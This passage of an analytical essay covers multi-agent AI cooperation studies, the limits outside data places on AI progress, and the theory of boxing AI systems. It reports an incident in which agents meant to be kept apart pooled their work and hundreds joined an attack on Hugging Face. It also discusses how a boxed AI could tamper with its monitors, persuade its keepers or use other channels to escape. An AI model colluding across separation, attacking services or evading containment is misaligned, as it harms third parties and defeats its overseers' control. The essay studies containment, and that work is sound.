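In a further experiment, the team removed the message board and left a note in a shared folder. The note, supposedly from another agent, asked for data. When the budget was four or eight queries, Sol's and Astra's agents left messages every time. GPT-6 Luna's agents never replied, although 149 of 150 saw the note. No model's agents started a conversation when the folder was empty. So the more communicative models still communicated without the messaging tool, but only when something prompted them.

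The experiment followed an incident in July 2026, when roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate during evaluations pooled their work. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Eichhorn and colleagues studied much smaller groups on one kind of task, with every model set to low reasoning effort. They also never mixed different models, so they could not test the specialisation that the patchwork hypothesis relies on.

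### The cost of learning from others

Reading and writing messages takes computation that an agent could spend on the problem itself. Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques (2026), in *From Solo to Social Learning*, propose a measure that takes this into account. They compare a group of agents that can observe each other with an equally large group that cannot, after both groups have used the same total number of tokens, *C*. If *J* is the average performance of the agents in a group, the social advantage is

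Δ*J*(*C*) = *J*<sub>social</sub>(*C*) − *J*<sub>solo</sub>(*C*)

The total includes every token any agent uses, even to decide whom to copy. Because both groups have the same number of agents, running many agents in parallel cannot create an advantage by itself. For example, if both groups reach 80% accuracy after 10 million tokens, the social advantage at that point is zero, even if the agents who copied got there in fewer rounds.

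Their first experiment was a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines. Ten agents played for 100 rounds with 25 levers, each with a different average payoff. Before pulling a lever, an agent could look at one other agent's last choice and payoff, but thinking about this used the same 4,096-token allowance as making the pull. The researchers first tested simple programs that use a standard formula to balance trying new levers against returning to ones that had given high rewards. These programs earned about 26 more units of reward over the game when they could observe each other, so the other agents' choices and payoffs contained useful information.

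Three language models gained no statistically significant advantage from observing each other. Their social advantages were +0.14 for Qwen3-14B, +0.37 for Ministral-3-14B and −1.24 for GPT-OSS-20B, none of them significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When GPT-OSS agents copied a lever, 93% of the time it was better than the best one they had found themselves. But the group soon settled on a few good levers and stopped looking for better ones. Qwen agents sometimes used up their tokens before choosing a lever, and completed a pull in only 81% of rounds, compared with 98% when they could not observe each other.

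Jha and colleagues tried to fix both problems. In one test, they reserved half of each agent's tokens for the pull. In another, they made agents try a new lever in 15% of turns without looking at anyone else. Each change fixed the problem it targeted, but neither made the social groups reliably better than solo groups given the same change. Narrow search is therefore only part of the explanation. The models also seem to be poor at weighing others' findings against their own.

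In the second experiment, the agents could improve what they copied. Each agent had *skill files*, written instructions that it read before a task and could revise afterwards. Groups of five worked for 49 rounds on the same 100 training examples from IFBench, a test of how well models follow detailed instructions. The researchers then tested the files on 200 new examples. With equal token use, the social groups scored 0.14 percentage points higher with GPT-OSS-120B and 0.98 higher with GLM-5.3-Flash. Neither difference was statistically significant.

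Copying did have some benefits. GLM's social groups found good instructions sooner, although the solo groups caught up by the end. GPT-OSS's social groups used about a third fewer tokens for learning. But copying again reduced variety. By the end of a GPT-OSS run, the five files the social agents were using typically came from a single early revision, while the solo agents' files came from nearly five different ones.

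When GLM's agents spread four observations over the whole run, their final accuracy was 2.4 points higher than when they made all four early, and 3 points higher than the solo groups' accuracy. The later files had been revised more and were more worth copying. This resembles Derex and Boyd's finding that groups of people do best when they are only partly connected. The gain also suggests that the poor results come partly from how these models choose to copy, and that developers could train them to choose better.

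### Why both results can stand

The two studies made different things scarce. Eichhorn's agents were short of observations. Once an agent had used its eight queries on a function, it could get more data only from other agents, however long it reasoned. In the skill-file experiment, every agent had the same 100 examples, so a copied file could save an agent work but contained little that it couldn't have discovered by using more tokens. The bandit problem falls in between, because another agent's pull provides new information, but the observer can usually get the same information by pulling that lever itself.

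Jha and colleagues also used small or inexpensive models, whereas the three large gains in Eichhorn's experiment all came from highly capable ones. Ten models in Eichhorn's experiment gained almost nothing, which fits Jha's results well. Eichhorn and colleagues did not compare groups that used equal numbers of tokens, so part of the measured gains could come from extra computation. Extra computation is unlikely to explain Argon's gain, because an isolated copy with more tokens would still have only eight observations per function.

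Other agents add most when they have something the others lack, such as their own experiments, private records or separate permissions. Copies that have all read the same material can still divide up the work and finish sooner, but they have less new information to share. Copies contained together would all lack the same outside information.

### Dividing one job between two agents

Splitting a job can even make the result worse. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains 652 programming tasks in which two agents add different features to the same program. The features are compatible but often require changes to the same parts of the code. Each agent works on its own copy and can message the other at any time. Software then merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features.

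Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on only 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent adding both features. Sending each other messages reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate. Many messages were vague, wrong or too late, and some agents ignored direct questions. Agents also broke promises about what they would change, or overwrote their partner's work because they believed the two versions would merge cleanly.

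Unlike the message board, this arrangement leaves each agent with less information than it would have alone. A single agent knows both features and sees every change, while each member of a pair sees only half of the job and has to learn the rest from messages. The result also comes from 2025 models working without a coordinator. Anthropic's team of five newer agents, described at the start, reached the same pass rate as one agent in half the time. So agents can coordinate well, but dividing work helps only when the gain in speed or information outweighs the added difficulty of coordinating.

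### Knowledge that outlasts the agents

Other agents can use what an AI agent discovers during a job only if somebody stores it outside the model.

*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared store of this kind, built from the successful work of more than 30 agents. When another agent is partway through a task, the system searches for a similar moment in an earlier run and shows the agent what happened next. Agents with access to the store succeeded more often and took fewer steps, both on household tasks in a text-based game and on web tasks. Weaker and stronger agents both benefited, and the benefit increased as the store grew. The test tasks could involve the same websites or similar room layouts as the stored ones, so the results mainly show that agents can reuse experience in familiar settings.

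*TerraLingua* (2026) looks for something closer to a culture. In its simulated world, agents search for food, have offspring and live for at most 100 time steps. They can leave written notes that others can read and change after the writer dies. In the main version, some notes formed long chains, each note building on an earlier one. The longest chain in each run averaged 175 notes. Agents used notes to share food locations, set rules for sharing energy and assign roles.

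When agents could write notes but not see them, the chains stayed short. This was almost inevitable, since agents can hardly build on notes they cannot see. More surprisingly, these populations survived longer, averaging 2,251 time steps compared with 1,671 in the main version, so sharing notes did not help populations last. The researchers think the agents may have coped better because they had less to process. Most notes in both versions contained nothing new, according to the Claude models that judged them.

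Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, used an even simpler system. Three agents with no memory of earlier rounds shared a text store in which records gradually became garbled and disappeared after about 16 rounds. Over 100 rounds, the agents repeatedly read and rewrote invented names and themes, which kept them going longer than any single record could last.

These simulations show that agents can maintain and extend a tradition. Cumulative culture also requires the tradition to get better at something, which neither study measured. The skill-file experiment did measure this. At the end, 83% of the files that GPT-OSS's social agents were using had been revised by one agent, copied by another, and then revised again. For GLM the share was 57%. This is cultural accumulation, though a short process of it, but at equal cost it gave no clear advantage over agents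 working alone.

Genewein and colleagues describe another way for knowledge to accumulate, in which developers can train each generation of models on the proofs, programs and reasoning that the previous one produced. AlphaZero improved similarly, by learning from its own games. Developers can disconnect a shared store of notes, but they can't do the same with knowledge that a model has absorbed into its weights through training.

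### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest known example of agents working together on one problem comes from mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The agents proved that a fluid starting at rest and pushed by a smooth force can reach unlimited speed in finite time, even though its total energy stays finite.

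The group that found the proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They finished about 88 hours after the company launched the first agents, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it. Work on the problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

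People organised much of this work. OpenAI's staff gave different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, some looking for a proof and others for a disproof, and encouraged them to try different approaches. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They later used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. Keeping the groups apart at first and combining their ideas later may have avoided the narrow search that Jha found, though OpenAI did not test this.

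A very large group of agents solved a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for about 90 years, but the result doesn't show how much the agents gained from communicating. OpenAI published no comparison with the same number of agents working independently, or with a smaller group given the same number of tokens. The underlying model was also much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI replaced it with a further trained version during the work.

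The gain in speed is easier to estimate. If 10,000 agents all worked for 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would take a single agent about a century at the same pace.

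## What institutions, experiments and outside data add

The agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem could test their proof in Lean without new data from the outside world. A team developing a drug needs such data. If everything already published is consistent both with a molecule damaging the liver and with it being harmless to the liver, more reasoning won't settle the question, and somebody has to run an experiment.

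Better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments needed to solve a problem, and more equipment can shorten the time they take. Suppose a disease has 1,000 possible causes, all equally likely on present knowledge, and each experiment gives a yes or a no. Testing the causes one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average, or about 40 years at one experiment a month. If an experiment can test many causes together, a cleverer researcher can rule out half of the remaining causes each time and finish in ten experiments, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. That takes ten months, and no researcher, however able, can reliably do it in fewer experiments. With ten laboratories, the researcher could number the causes in binary, run all ten experiments at once, one for each digit, and finish in a month.

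Outside answers also come from people. A company learns whether its product is useful by seeing whether customers buy it. An applicant who can perfectly predict a regulator's approval still needs the regulator to grant it. Some work is physical, such as wiring a circuit or giving an injection.

### Substitutes and complements

Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can replace another:

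*Y* = (Σ *aᵢxᵢ*<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

*Y* is the output, each *xᵢ* is the amount of one input, and the weights *aᵢ* add up to 1. The number ρ, which is never more than 1, sets how easily the inputs can replace each other. In this example, the two inputs are the model's reasoning and everything it gets from outside, such as experimental results, and each has a weight of 0.5. One unit of each gives an output of 1 for any value of ρ. The table shows the output for other amounts.

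| ρ | Outside input removed | Outside input cut to a tenth | Reasoning multiplied by 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 50.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 30.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 10 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.18 | 1.98 |

At ρ = 1 the formula is an ordinary average and the inputs are perfect substitutes. At ρ = 0.5, removing one input with the other at 1 leaves an output of (0.5 × √1)² = 0.25. The formula is undefined at ρ = 0, but as ρ approaches zero it approaches the product *x₁*<sup>0.5</sup>*x₂*<sup>0.5</sup>, which is zero if either input is zero. When ρ is negative, output also approaches zero as either input does. The two inputs are complements for every ρ below 1, and they depend on each other more strongly as ρ falls.

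The value of ρ determines how much isolation weakens a system, both at first and after the system adjusts. At ρ = 0.5, a system that loses all outside input can recover its old output by doing four times as much reasoning, since (0.5 × √4)² = 1. Isolation then gains the system's keeper some time and makes the system more expensive to run, but does little else. At ρ = 0 or below, no amount of reasoning makes up for a complete loss. If a tenth of the outside input remains, ten times as much reasoning restores the old output at ρ = 0, but at ρ = −1 output can never rise above a fifth of its old level.

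ρ is a property of the kind of work rather than the model, so the same model can have a high ρ for one job and a low one for another. ρ can also rise over time. A builder who runs out of nails has to stop for the afternoon, but by next month will have found screws to use instead.

### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

Once a model has learned mathematics, it needs very little from outside to do more of it. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, and it can run on the same computer as the model without a network connection.

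Progress in mathematics has been very fast. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the previous record for a single year was four. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem, on 20 November. A computer can search by brute force for counterexamples, single cases that disprove a general claim, but these made up only a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

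The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis shows how little help a model may need. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether *n* yes-or-no variables can be set to meet every condition on a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2*ⁿ* steps. Better methods shrink the exponent, but if the hypothesis were true, it would still have to grow in proportion to *n*. Anthropic's *A 2<sup>o(n)</sup> Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a method whose exponent grows more slowly than *n*, using 14 million tokens of output and no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation, and the result has a formal proof in Lean. An internal OpenAI model independently refuted the hypothesis at about the same time.

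The Navier–Stokes project used roughly 9,000 times as many tokens, so that proof is a poor guide to what AI mathematics usually requires. In October OpenAI released 372 other results, of which 63% are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of them came from a single agent and a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the computing cost at $100 to $1,000 per result. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so if the failures cost as much as the successes, the cost per result is about eleven times as high, which is still cheap.

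None of this removes dependence in learning. The Anthropic paper cites 92 works, and generations of computer scientists had worked out why 3-SAT was the right problem to ask about. People also still do a little of the checking. Only 42% of OpenAI's 372 results came with a complete Lean proof, and within days three of the proofs had been removed and 14 others had needed repairs. Lean also can't check whether a formal statement matches the problem mathematicians had in mind, so somebody has to read it. Szeider did this for OpenAI's version in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that the formal statement was the intended one, with a weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis.

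Szeider also calculated that OpenAI's algorithm, even in its best form, becomes faster than trying every possibility only when the input has at least 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and clauses. The observable universe contains about 2<sup>266</sup> atoms. The result therefore overturns a foundation of the theory without speeding up any calculation that anyone could run. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, likewise knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results, though he has no doubt that some would follow once mathematicians understood the new ideas. He adds that people could also have AI do the work of understanding and applying those ideas. In mathematics, then, ρ for finding answers looks high, but that is little evidence of how much the answers affect the world.

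### Laboratories and clinics

Much of the work in biology is waiting for processes that faster reasoning does not shorten. Human cells in a dish typically take about a day to divide, a mouse takes weeks to grow up, and a trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years.

When thinking and waiting follow one another, their times add up, which makes ρ equal to −1. Suppose a project spends half of its time on thinking and half on laboratory work. If thinking becomes *x₁* times as fast and laboratory work *x₂* times as fast, the project takes 0.5/*x₁* + 0.5/*x₂* of its original time. Its speed is one divided by that sum, which is the formula above with this value of ρ. If only thinking speeds up, and becomes a hundred times as fast, the whole project becomes only 1.98 times as fast. If laboratory work originally took 90% of the time, the project becomes just 11% faster. Computer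 engineers call this Amdahl's law.

The calculation assumes that the number of experiments stays the same, and the example of the 1,000 causes shows why it might not. A model that chooses experiments well could need far fewer, which would save laboratory time as well as thinking time. Prediction can also replace some measurements. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of many proteins that researchers would otherwise have to measure, but it could learn to do so only because laboratories had already measured many others. Prediction is likely to work best for cases similar to those already measured and worst for a new drug in a human body, where a wrong prediction also does the most harm.

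Even very capable AI could therefore make slow progress in medicine. Genewein and colleagues, who take the prospect of superintelligence seriously, say that it would not be certain to cure ageing. They also explain why a bottleneck may not last. They cautiously estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI job falls fourfold each year, so a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. As that cost falls, the work that still needs people holds up the rest, and the pressure to automate it grows. The formula gives a rough idea of how strong that pressure could be. With ρ = −1, once reasoning is a hundred times as plentiful, a small addition to laboratory capacity adds nearly four times as much output as it did before. That is a strong reason to build automated laboratories, although a trial that measures five-year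 survival would still take five years.

### AI research

Research on AI itself falls between these cases. Its experiments run on computers, without cells or patients, but they take time on expensive chips, and the results don't determine which question to study next.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models use experiments on eight open-ended research tasks, such as selecting training data or protecting a model against hostile prompts. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A second model, the same one every time, wrote and ran the code, which kept programming skill out of the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single chip. For comparison, 24 human experts, at least two per task, used the same coding model but had no AI help with the design. The best human attempt on each task served as the standard.

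The multiplier is the expert's computing time to reach a score divided by the model's. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost per run. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there were only eight tasks. The best multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Before that, it doubled every 14 months.

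Jaffe and Sherburn also compared only the quality of the final results, ignoring computing time. On this measure, the models' scores relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. So models are quickly learning to reach expert results with fewer experiments, but their results on a full budget are improving at the same pace as before. The tasks were also designed to give quick feedback, which suits machines.

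On this measure, skill multiplies experiments, much as it does when ρ = 0. Ten times the skill would offset a tenfold cut in computing, but no amount of skill would help a researcher with no chips. The match is only rough because the test measured time on one chip. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a bigger cluster allows more experiments per round, whereas a longer run allows more rounds of learning from the results.

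Choosing what to study is harder for models, or at least harder to measure. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had models pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' preference on 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and another human researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. In political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but fell far short on the concrete approaches.

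Two of these tests score a model by its agreement with people, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. We can only learn later whether a neglected question was worth asking. Jaffe and Sherburn score real outcomes instead of agreement, but to do so they had to set the questions themselves.

An AI company's research depends on all of these skills together. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's safety report on the model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which the report attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

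The 88% is the share of changes in which people took part, whether they typed one sentence of guidance or rewrote half the code. If the other 12% took no time and nothing else became faster, the work would speed up by only about 14%, but AI presumably also speeds up many of the changes that involve people. The lack of overall acceleration is more informative than the 88%, because it suggests that something other than writing code was holding the research back.

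A few weeks later, the company's position sounded different. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the lab, described recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, as a major factor in its growing capabilities. Both statements can be true if AI now does much of the work that keeps progress on its old path, or if progress sped up after the earlier assessment. An interview with an executive is weaker evidence than a formal assessment that uses an index, so DeepMind has offered little evidence of acceleration so far.

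### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) bases much of its case on the difference between capability, which is what a system can do when given a task, and power, which is the ability to change one's surroundings. Human history fits this distinction, since people gained power through better knowledge and technology while their brains stayed much the same. On this view, a rise in AI capability does not by itself give an AI system power. It may give power to the people who use the system, and society can decide how much to hand over. In the notation used earlier, power depends on *r*, the outside resources, as well as on *P*.

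They also expect capability to spread slowly. A review in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, explains their three stages with an example from law. Training a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and getting law firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion. Most advances in generative AI so far belong to the first stage. Passing the bar exam doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's job, because the job doesn't consist of answering exam questions. In a May 2025 follow-up, "AGI is not a milestone", Narayanan and Kapoor add that no threshold of capability will lead to sudden impacts.

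The word "normal" has caused some confusion, since *AI as Normal Technology* counts even electricity and the internet as normal. Critics object to the comparison with past technologies more than to the forecast. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that the paper infers continuity with those technologies from gradual impacts, when the impacts may be gradual only at first. The essay accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but treats AI's effect on what it means to be human as more important. According to another reply, *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, people moved to work that needed brains when machines replaced muscle, and it is unclear what work would be left for them if machines replaced brains as well.

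The distinction between capability and power is sound for containment, but the forecast of slow diffusion is less useful, because diffusion describes how long thousands of firms take to change their habits. An AI system that needed a laboratory test or a bank account would not have to wait for the average firm. One supplier that doesn't vet its customers would be enough. Yudkowsky's objection also applies, since a capable system might obtain resources that nobody meant to give it by earning money, persuading people or breaking into computers. A keeper would then have to monitor the places where resources are transferred.

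In *What General Intelligence Requires*, the lawyer Subhomoy Bakshi makes the much stronger claim that general intelligence can't exist without institutions, incentives and the transmission of knowledge, and that no advance in model design can supply them. Bakshi argues, for example, that an agent whose words have no connection to the shared world could not be a witness or a party to a contract. Bakshi acknowledges that humans are the only general intelligence available for study, and uses a test of necessity to separate what any intelligence would need from what humans happen to have, but such a test is hard to apply to a single case. The contract example also concerns legal standing more than intelligence, since a system that can't sign a lease can still work out which lease to sign and find a person to sign it.

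## Boxing: what isolation takes away and what it leaves

Boxing is meant to keep an AI system from reaching people who can act on its plans. A system that works out which lease to sign, for example, still has to reach somebody who can sign it. The idea is older than today's language models, and most of the theory behind it concerns a superintelligence rather than any system that existed at the time.

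### From oracles to levels of containment

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) studied an *oracle*, an AI that does nothing except answer questions. An oracle should be the easiest system to box, because it only needs to receive questions and send answers. They still found considerable difficulties with every method of controlling it, and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

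Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats boxing as a form of *capability control*, which means limiting what an AI can do rather than shaping its goals. According to a summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he discusses it alongside incentives, "stunting" and tripwires. A box can be physical, such as a metal cage that blocks radio waves, or it can restrict information, at the extreme allowing only typed questions and yes-or-no answers. Stunting means giving the system slow hardware or little data. A tripwire shuts the system down if it shows a forbidden behaviour or a new ability. Bostrom doubted that any of these would be enough. A clever system might manipulate the people who pass messages in and out, and a stunted one may be either too weak to be useful or strong enough to overcome its limits.

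In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), which expands their 2016 paper, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy treat boxing as a computer security problem. They do not think a box can hold a superintelligence forever. The box is meant to let researchers test a system before they trust it.

Babcock and colleagues sort containment by how much it burdens the developer. Light containment uses convenient, ordinary measures such as firewalls and virtual machines (simulated computers inside real ones). Medium containment adds a modest burden, such as erasing between runs whatever the system has learned about its researchers. Heavy containment is meant to hold a superintelligence almost regardless of the burden, perhaps by allowing only a few yes-or-no answers in shuffled order. They expect developers in a race to reject heavy containment because it would make them fall behind.

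Unplugging the network cable isn't enough to contain an AI system. A disconnected system might still tamper with the software that monitors it or with the results of tests run on it, and its operators could then release it based on false evidence.

### The incomputability result

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) offers a mathematical proof that perfect containment is impossible. It defines containment as a procedure that correctly decides, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm people, and allows it to run only if it would not.

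The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose that somebody did have a perfect harm checker. They could take any program *T* with any input *I* and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run *T* on *I*.
2. Do something harmful.

The new program reaches step 2 only if *T* stops, so it is harmful exactly when *T* stops. Checking it for harm would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. No procedure can do that for every *T*, so the perfect harm checker can't exist. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program, which makes checking it as hard as checking every program.

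*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, accepts the proof but denies that it rules out safe systems. The proof shows that no single procedure works for all programs, but a keeper needs to assess only one particular system. Likewise, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but we can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is very pessimistic about boxing, also notes that the result applies only to arbitrary programs.

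CSER adds that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. This is less realistic now that many agents have code interpreters, but a time limit would have much the same effect. If the scaffold stops every program after an hour, anyone can find out whether *T* finishes in time by running it for that long, and the contradiction disappears. A keeper can also use a cautious checker that sometimes rejects harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate checking is possible, with some rate of error.

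The argument is stronger in practice than in theory. Engineers can verify restricted programs, such as train schedulers, but a system that helps fight epidemics needs information about much of the world. CSER agrees that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

The proof is about predicting harm, but boxing requires no prediction because it isolates every program. The proof itself assumes that boxes work, since it treats running *T* as harmless on the grounds that an isolated machine can't affect the outside world. The halting problem therefore won't make real boxes fail, though faulty software or a persuaded keeper may.

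### The channels one by one

Keepers can close some channels and leave others open. The price of closing each one depends on the work.

Without the web, a system keeps whatever it learned in training but loses current information and the ability to look up specialist facts. A stored copy of the web restores much of this, and OpenAI's agents used one while they worked on the Navier–Stokes problem. The system still can't get news from after the date of the copy or act through websites, for example by sending a message or selling something. A live connection would allow both, but it would also let information out, since even a request for a page sends something.

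Many tools need no network. A proof checker or a code interpreter can run inside the box, so an isolated Fable 5.1 could keep the 43.6 points that its tools added on charts. But every added program may contain a flaw that makes the box less secure. Babcock and colleagues found that each of the main products for isolating software had had critical flaws within the previous two years. They thought people could probably repair the flaws that people could find, but saw no reason to expect the products to withstand a mind smarter than a human. Since then, Claude Mythos Preview has found flaws that people had missed for decades. Operators can use such models to repair a box before putting anything in it, but they can't be sure of finding everything the system inside might find. Removing the tools is safer, and the system can still reason and recall, but it can't check its work by running it.

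A model cut off from other agents works more slowly and loses access to any observations that only those agents have. It can still produce arguments for and against a claim as it reasons.

Stored memory, such as a file of notes, lets an agent continue a long job and learn from its mistakes. It also lets the agent build up knowledge of its keepers and the box across runs. Erasing the notes after each job removes that knowledge, but the agent then starts every job afresh. As a compromise, people can choose which notes to keep. Erasing notes doesn't change the model's weights, and some of the erased knowledge may return if the developer later trains the model on records of its earlier runs.

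Human readers are the hardest channel to close, because a system whose output nobody reads is useless. *On Controllability of AI* cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who observed that a box which leaks no information at all is "impossible, or at least pointless". Keepers can instead narrow the channel, for example to ten yes-or-no answers, which can convey only 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different messages. That leaves little room for persuasion, but it also leaves no room for an explanation, a design or a proof.

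There is little evidence about whether a boxed AI could persuade people to release it. In an informal experiment by Yudkowsky, one person played the AI and tried to talk another into letting it out. Babcock and colleagues took the results as a reason to think that human keepers are a weak point, but the experiment involved no real AI and tested no countermeasures. They also suggested keeping books on psychology and negotiation away from the system, along with the manuals for its own hardware. They argued that this would be easier than keeping ordinary secrets, because researchers control everything the system learns from. Developers of language models have much less control, because they train their models on enormous collections of human writing.

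Blocking physical action doesn't hinder an AI that does mathematics, but it makes a robot useless. A system blocked this way can't move things itself, but it keeps its knowledge of how to move them, and a person who reads its output can use that knowledge to act.

### Two opposite inferences

Boxing an AI weakens the abilities its keepers fear only if those abilities depend strongly on its surroundings while it is in use. Whether the AI needed those surroundings to learn doesn't matter, because the learning is already over. Mathematical ability doesn't depend strongly on tools, since Mythos 5.1 did nearly as well without them. Persuasion would probably survive boxing too, because it needs little more than a conversation. Weakness also doesn't guarantee safety, because a weak AI can do harm if its keepers follow its bad advice. It may not be necessary for safety either, since a good box might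 hold a strong AI.

The same premise also leads people to the opposite conclusion, that boxing won't last because owners will connect any AI that has to be connected to be useful. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, says that an AI must interact with the world to be useful and that a boxed AI may fall behind a less careful owner's unboxed one. This inference requires dependence in use or in effect for the work that people will pay for, and competition strong enough to make owners give up the box.

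The inference fails where valuable work needs few channels. A company can keep a theorem prover offline for years and lose very little. "Connected" is also too broad a word, since a system that needs today's share prices does not need an email account. And a box that researchers use only for testing doesn't have to last. The reading guide itself suggests that a controlled AI might be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one, or at least help people reach a more stable situation. But the inference is fairly strong for most office work, because an assistant that can't read new messages or send replies is worth much less than one that can.

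In practice, the two inferences are in tension. If a system in use depends heavily on its environment, boxing weakens it a great deal, so few owners will want to box it. A system that depends little on its environment stays useful in a box, so its owners may keep it boxed, but it also remains very capable. Boxing is most attractive when the system needs a channel for harmful work that it doesn't need for useful work.

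### A prover whose text matters

Cryptography is an example of what an AI can do with text alone. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published results that its unreleased Claude models had found about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some new encryption systems, which cryptographers hope will resist future quantum computers, rely on certain lattice problems being hard to solve.

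The main result is a method for attacking lattices with extra algebraic structure on a quantum computer. Its running time is *quasi-polynomial*, meaning that it grows faster than any fixed power of the problem size *n* but much more slowly than 2*ⁿ*. An invented example shows why such a method can be important in theory but useless in practice. Suppose the old attack takes 2*ⁿ* steps and the new one takes 2 to the power 100(log₂ *n*)². When *n* is 1,024, the new attack is far worse, needing 2<sup>10,000</sup> steps to the old one's 2<sup>1,024</sup>. When *n* is about a million, the new attack needs 2<sup>40,000</sup> steps and the old one more than 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>.

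In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers reviewed the real attack. Against the current US standards, it needs vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. The panel still advised engineers to use the highest security level that each application can support and to design systems that can switch schemes quickly. It also urged standards bodies to approve more alternatives based on different designs, even if they are less efficient. Other results in the same collection strengthened the case for lattices without the extra structure. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), published by the next day, gave guidance to people who use or plan to use the affected standards.

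An earlier case had a more direct effect. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that Mythos Preview found on HAWK, a candidate standard for digital signatures, which show who sent a message. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the estimated work needed to recover a key from 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup> steps, a factor of about 67 million (The Hacker News, 2026). The two larger versions remained impractical to attack, but HAWK's designers withdrew it from the US evaluation (Wetmore, *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, 2026). The work took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, and people intervened mainly to encourage the model not to give up (Willison, 2026).

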